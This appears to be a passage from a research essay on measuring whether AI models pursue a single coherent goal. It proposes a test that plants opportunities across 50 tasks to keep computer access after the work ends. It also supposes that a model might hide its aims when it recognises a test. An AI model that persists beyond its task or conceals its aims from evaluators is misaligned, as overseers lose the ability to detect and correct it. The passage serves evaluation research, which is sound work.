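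Tests of unified goals are scarce partly because there are no known right answers to score them against. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with right answers for that reason, and they name extracting hidden goals as important further work. Sohl-Dickstein writes that finding good objective measures of coherence would itself be a major research contribution. For AI models, he suggests measuring how well performance holds up under small changes to the task or to the random seed used in training. But that also tests reliability, and a model could pass it without having a single goal.

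Companies also have less reason to pay for such tests, since they may never notice whether an agent's refunds and database repairs serve the same goal.

A better test would name a simple aim in advance, such as keeping access to a computer after the work is finished. Researchers could put an opportunity to pursue that aim into 50 unrelated tasks, without mentioning it in any prompt, and set up each task so that taking the opportunity makes the assigned work slightly worse. A model with that aim should still take the opportunity in most of the tasks, whatever character it is playing, and should look for another route when the researchers block the easiest one. If a model's behaviour depended mainly on the task or the character, that would count against it having a single purpose of this kind.

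A positive result would be much stronger evidence than a negative one, because researchers can test only for the aims they think of, and a model that recognized the test might not act on its aims.
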